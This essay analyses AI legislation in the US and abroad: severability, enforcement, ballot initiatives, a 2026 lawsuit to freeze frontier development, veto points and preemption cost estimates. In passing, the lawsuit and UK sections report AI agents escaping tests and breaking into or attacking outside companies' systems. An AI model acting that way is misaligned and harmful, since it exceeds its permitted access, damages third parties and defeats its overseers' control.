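A severability clause provides that the rest of a law stays in force if judges strike down one part. Illinois has the same general rule for all its statutes. In California, when a law has such a clause, courts presume that the rest stands, but the remaining parts must be able to work on their own, as the state's Supreme Court explained in *California Redevelopment Association v. Matosantos* (2011).

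If a court struck down the duty in SB 315 to write and publish a safety framework, developers could still report incidents, but an auditor hired to check compliance with the framework would have nothing to check. A severability clause can't fix that, so drafters would have to give the auditor a separate task, such as checking the incident reports.

Severability can also undo a political bargain. If Congress banned state frontier rules in exchange for federal ones, and a court struck down only the federal duties, the states would still be barred from regulating and would have no federal rules in return. Congress could prevent this by stating that neither part can survive without the other, but then a successful challenge to one would invalidate both.

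### Leaving enforcement to the attorney general

Business groups tend to oppose a law less strongly if private lawyers can't sue under it. Only the state attorney general can enforce SB 315 (Latham & Watkins, 2026) and most of Connecticut's SB 5 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). SB 5 makes an exception for companion chatbots, letting users and the parents of minors sue for actual and punitive damages.

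A rule that only one official can enforce depends on that official's budget and opinions. Colorado's attorney general had sole power to enforce the state's 2024 AI law, which he had called "really problematic", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026).

Public enforcement also makes a law easier to challenge in advance, because a company knows whom to sue. Texas avoided this in 2021 by leaving enforcement of an abortion ban entirely to private lawsuits. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court let only a small part of the clinics' advance challenge continue, largely because most of the officials they had sued didn't enforce the ban. An AI law enforced this way would be harder to block before it took effect, but probably also much harder to pass, because it would expose developers to private lawsuits.

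### Borrowed texts and larger bills

By copying a law already in force elsewhere, Illinois got a text that large developers had accepted. But copying also repeats the original's weaknesses, which then take more work to fix. The California, New York and Illinois laws and Connecticut's whistleblower rules all cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a new developer could build an equally capable one without being covered. Four legislatures would have to amend their laws to close the gap.

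Dickinson sees this as a general fault of laws written for a specific technology, because lawmakers have to guess how it will develop. One remedy is to let an agency adjust the threshold, but that would give opponents another place to seek delay or a weaker rule. During the talks on California's SB 53, the bill's sponsor gave up a proposal to grant the attorney general a similar power.

An AI measure that would struggle to get its own vote can pass as part of a must-pass bill. The defence bill of December 2024 included a provision, supported by Encode, declaring that AI should not compromise safeguards in nuclear weapons systems, such as the need for human action to carry out a president's decision to use the weapons. Few members had a reason to oppose it, and it placed no duties on AI developers. Measures that would restrict companies or override states have been harder to add to such bills.

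### Going to the voters

In some states, supporters can bypass the legislature with a ballot initiative. They draft a law, collect enough signatures and put it to a public vote. California allows this for ordinary laws, but New York, Illinois and Connecticut don't, and there is no federal ballot initiative.

The threat of a public vote can be enough to make a legislature pass a law. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a California property developer, paid for a campaign that gathered more than 600,000 signatures for a consumer privacy initiative. Technology companies opposed it but had reason to fear it would pass. The California legislature can't amend an initiative without another public vote unless the initiative allows it. Legislators offered Mactaggart a privacy bill instead. Both chambers passed it unanimously and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on 28 June, the last day Mactaggart could withdraw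 his measure.

Mactaggart made concessions too. His initiative would have let consumers sue over most violations, but the bill mostly limited their lawsuits to certain data breaches. Worried that legislators would weaken the law later, he returned in 2020 with Proposition 24, which voters approved. It created the state's privacy agency and lets legislators amend the law only in ways that further its purposes.

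Companies can also use initiatives. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other firms spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, which exempted their drivers from a state employment law. Legislators need a seven-eighths majority to amend the proposition. When the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a California initiative on AI chatbots in 2025, OpenAI filed a rival one. The two merged their proposals in January 2026.

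### A lawsuit to freeze development

An older California initiative is now an obstacle for opponents of frontier AI. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to bar the companies from building or releasing systems more capable than their current best models, and to bar AI systems from directing AI research on their own. Nagle writes in *Just the Docs* that the suit makes a single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, and cite incidents in which AI agents escaped tests and entered outside computer systems.

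Before a judge considers that argument, the nonprofits must show that they have standing. Until 2004, anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the public. Voters then passed Proposition 64, whose supporters complained of frivolous suits against small businesses. Private plaintiffs must now have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, and an organisation can't rely on its members' losses.

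The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms the companies' models threaten, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. In California, this can be enough to give them standing to sue. In *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc* (2023), Justice Evans wrote for a unanimous state Supreme Court that an organisation has standing if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens a genuine mission it already had. Spending on the lawsuit itself doesn't count. In that case, a doctors' association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy, and the court let its claim continue.

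For example, if Heat Initiative moved staff from another project to help families harmed by chatbots, the staff's time could count, but hours spent gathering evidence for the complaint would not. The companies could also argue that the groups chose to campaign on AI and would have spent the money anyway, or that the spending was a response to the industry rather than to any one company.

Federal courts are less receptive to this theory. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by campaigning against something it opposes. The nonprofits therefore have a better chance in a California court. Even with standing, they would have to persuade a judge that developing more capable models is a public nuisance, and that a court should freeze the work of five companies to stop it.

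Proposition 64's limits don't apply to California's attorney general or district attorneys, who could bring a similar claim without having lost money. Attorneys general in other states are already seeking limits on development. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the eight states that sued the company in October want to stop it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. After Florida filed the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The company's chief executive had already endorsed an industry slowdown that month, so the request may not have caused the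 pause.

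## Are many veto points a fault or a safeguard?

Veto points helped defeat California's SB 1047 in 2024 and a federal moratorium on state AI laws a year later. Few people welcomed both results. It is hard to judge whether veto points improve AI rules overall, and tempting to judge them instead by whether they stopped a bill one dislikes.

### Time to find mistakes

A slow process gives people time to find errors. The bill for Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022, covered "high-impact" AI systems but left their definition to later regulations. Critics objected, and in 2023 ministers proposed a definition. By contrast, nobody had a chance to comment on the US Commerce Department's June 2026 letter, which cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from the company's own models.

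Errors are likely because AI changes quickly. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that many proposals define frontier models by features such as the computing power used to train them. Many of those thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from an extra stage of training. Ball would rather regulate companies than individual models.

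But veto points also make such errors harder to correct, since an amending bill has to get through the same steps.

Different states can also try different rules and learn from the results. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), about 9% of the state AI bills it tracked that year became law, and legislators moved from broad laws like Colorado's towards narrower disclosure rules. That shift looks like learning, but because Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, other states could learn how hard it was to defend politically, not whether it reduced discrimination.

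### The danger of a single regulator

Ball's larger worry is a central government regulator with broad power over AI. Its staff would depend on developers for technical knowledge and might come to see problems as developers do, even without corruption. AI also threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and Ball fears that they would all press the agency to hold the technology back, for example by requiring a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with their work. He thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

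He also doubts that Congress would fund the regulator properly. Both parties support export controls on AI chips, yet the Commerce bureau that enforces them has lacked money and uses outdated computer systems.

Under Ball's alternative, the government would authorise several private bodies to oversee developers, and each developer could choose whether to join one. A developer that met its body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by users who misuse its models. The bodies would compete for developers, so there is a risk that they would attract them by being lenient. Ball acknowledges this risk and proposes safeguards.

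This is a good argument against concentrating power, but not an argument for many veto points. An agency could be powerful and still need ten approvals for every rule, and each approval would give the industries on Ball's list another chance to lobby. His own plan would also have to pass a legislature, because only a statute could give developers the legal protection he proposes.

### Calls for more evidence

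In his veto message on SB 1047, Governor Newsom wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. If they were right, a process that delays strict rules until researchers know more is a useful safeguard.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone some rules, such as a ban on releasing certain models, but strengthens the case for others, such as requiring developers to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Governments need that information to find out whether a ban is justified. Developers hold much of the evidence and have little reason to publish what makes them look bad.

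They also describe calls for more research as an old way to delay regulation, used in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Their main AI example is a 2024 article by 17 researchers who wanted strong policies to be held to a high standard of evidence. The article didn't disclose that five of the 17 had ties to companies.

Undisclosed interests are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, also helped lead the expert group whose advice on transparency and incident reporting shaped California's SB 53, so someone who asks for evidence may also support rules that produce it.

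The case for many veto points is weaker if they stop light reporting rules as well as premature bans, because reporting gives the government evidence. The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal only asked for information, but it never became a rule, so the government lost a source of the evidence that sceptics of regulation had asked for.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they treat such rules as a light burden. An independent risk assessment costs more than filling in a form, and a court may see a duty to publish risk judgements as compelled speech.

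### When waiting closes the option

Delay does the least harm when a government can still act later. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines what could take that ability away. He imagines an international agreement to limit large training runs, which would require governments to know where most AI chips are, and lists 15 developments that would make such limits harder to impose.

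He judges five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse, including the training of a model that could cause a catastrophe or help build one that could. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The model is also easy to copy, and there is no known way to prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted.

The same list includes better training methods, which weaken computing thresholds. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, or 9 to 3,600 over a two-year delay.

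These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he accepts that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He concludes that governments should act early. Critics could draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, since governments that impose strict rules may give up large benefits to prevent a danger that doesn't exist.

A simple calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose strict rules cost 1 unit and would prevent a catastrophe costing 100, and that there is a 10% chance the danger is real. Acting now costs 1. A government that waits will learn whether the danger is real and pay for rules only if it is, but there is a probability *q* that it learns too late. The expected cost of waiting is

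0.1 × [(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 100] = 0.1 + 9.9*q*.

Waiting is better only if *q* is below about 9%. If the chance that the danger is real were 1% instead of 10%, waiting would be better for any *q* below 100%. The numbers are invented, but much of the real dispute is about these two probabilities. Measures that cost little now, such as tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers, are easier to justify under either view, and Barnett recommends both.

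Delay also tends to favour whoever can afford to keep fighting. A large company can pay lobbyists to oppose the same bill every year, while a volunteer campaign may run out of money or attention. But this advantage can shift, as the spending in support of Alex Bores showed.

### Fifty rulebooks and $600 billion

Many businesses complain instead that too many American jurisdictions can make AI rules. Crenshaw, of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reports that 65% of small businesses worry about legal and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. This figure doesn't measure what the laws actually cost.

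CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by the trade group's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, adds up two kinds of federal budget gains from 2026 to 2035.

| Source of the gain | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper contracts for professional services | $1.3 trillion in contracts × 15% higher productivity for AI users × 20% more adoption | $39 billion |
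| Higher tax revenue | GDP rises gradually to 1.5% above its forecast level by 2035, and the government collects 17.3% of the extra output | $561 billion |

Wagener gives no source for the 20% increase in adoption, and he assumes that competition would make contractors pass on all their savings. But the tax revenue matters much more, and it rests on a mistaken comparison.

The 1.5% comes from a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model (Arnon, 2025). *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* compares an economy that uses generative AI with one that doesn't. Wagener counts the whole difference as the benefit of preempting state laws. That would be right only if AI added nothing to the economy without preemption, but his own calculation for contractors implies that they would use AI even without preemption.

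If preemption instead made AI's contribution to GDP 20% larger than it would otherwise be, only a sixth of the $561 billion, or about $94 billion, would depend on preemption. The true figure could be higher or lower, because nobody has measured how much state laws slow adoption.

Other estimates point to the same problem, because CCIA's figure for removing state laws is larger than two estimates for all AI. In very preliminary work, Arnon put the effect of all AI on federal deficits at $400 billion over the same ten years. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way, combined his growth figures with the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb and got about $435 billion.

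Six months earlier, Wagener's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (CCIA, 2025) had put the benefit lower, at up to $269 billion, using a different growth forecast. Neither estimate subtracts the value of any harm the state laws would prevent.

The number of state AI laws also overstates the burden on companies. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 136 that year, but only 26 placed duties on private developers or businesses using AI. Many of those 26 were narrow, such as a California rule requiring food delivery apps to let customers reach a human. Consumer Federation of America (2025) notes that Ball himself considered only a few dozen of the more than 1,000 state bills to be substantive regulation. States have continued to legislate, with 109 AI laws enacted in 29 states by 1 July 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States keep passing AI laws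 despite Trump’s push to stop patchwork*.

*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Family Studies, looked at 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found such duties in 33 of them, across 12 states. Hayden sees the laws as evidence that Americans broadly agree on what they want from AI regulation. He still accepts narrow preemption that would leave states free to protect children and consumers more strongly.

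CCIA has a reasonable point that one law can matter more than a hundred if it applies in a large state or makes insurers unwilling to cover a product. A federal standard could solve that problem. But an essay on the New York State Senate's website, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, argues that companies are really choosing between state laws and almost no lasting federal law. Those were still the options in December 2026.

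### Do countries with fewer veto players act sooner?

If veto players were the main obstacle to AI rules, countries with few of them should have regulated first and most strictly. Casper and colleagues provide a rough test. They listed 15 measures that would help governments gather evidence, such as registering models and reporting incidents, and checked which each government had adopted by February 2025.

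| Government | Adopted | Partly adopted | Only proposed or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| United States (federal) | 1 | 0 | 14 |

The EU came out well ahead in the count, although its laws need the support of the Commission, the Parliament and a large majority of the 27 member governments. Britain, where one party held a large majority in the House of Commons, had adopted one measure, its AI Security Institute. The count treats all 15 measures as equally important, includes EU duties that had not yet taken effect, and predates the American state frontier laws. Even so, the count is hard to reconcile with the idea that fewer veto players reliably produce more regulation.

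In July 2024 the British government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models. About 20 months later it had published neither a bill nor a consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. Its next legislative programme also left out a dedicated AI bill (Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026*, 2026). A Labour MP, Alex Sobel, has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but bills from individual members rarely pass without government support, which his lacks (Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

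The government moved faster after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked outside companies in the summer of 2026. On 19 October it proposed an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Miller, in *Cyber security*, finds the clause too weak because it lets officials gather information after an AI agent causes an incident but leaves reporting near misses voluntary. Both could be right, since a power can cover many companies but apply only in limited circumstances.

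South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, days after parliament impeached the president. The opposition controlled parliament, but the bill passed almost unanimously. The act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, so South Korea acted early but not very strictly.

Canada's bill did not pass. The government had no majority, and the bill was still in committee in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session, which killed all unfinished government bills. A year later, ministers had not introduced a replacement.

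China has regulated AI mostly through its agencies. They published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and final ones three months later, faster than any comparable American or European law. But the final rules were softer. The draft required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate, while under the final rules they only had to take steps to improve its accuracy. The agencies were balancing control of information against the growth of Chinese AI companies. A rule can therefore lose strength even where no opposition party or independent court can block it. At the start of 2026, China still had no comprehensive AI law.

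Tsebelis's model explains parts of this record. South Korea's rival parties wanted similar things, so change was possible despite the political crisis. Canada's minority government needed votes from other parties and ran out of time. The model also fits Britain, which added an AI clause to an existing bill within months.

The model doesn't explain why British ministers waited two years to act, because it treats a single-party government as one player with a known preference. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. An undecided government can leave the law unchanged as effectively as a legislative chamber that opposes the change.

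The British government's preferences can also change quickly, even when the number of people who could stop an AI law stays the same. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, showed little interest in AI at first. After a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the AI Security Institute, he took personal charge of the issue and promised to push for major safeguards before Britain hosts the G20 summit in November 2027, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* His AI minister had already said in October, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).
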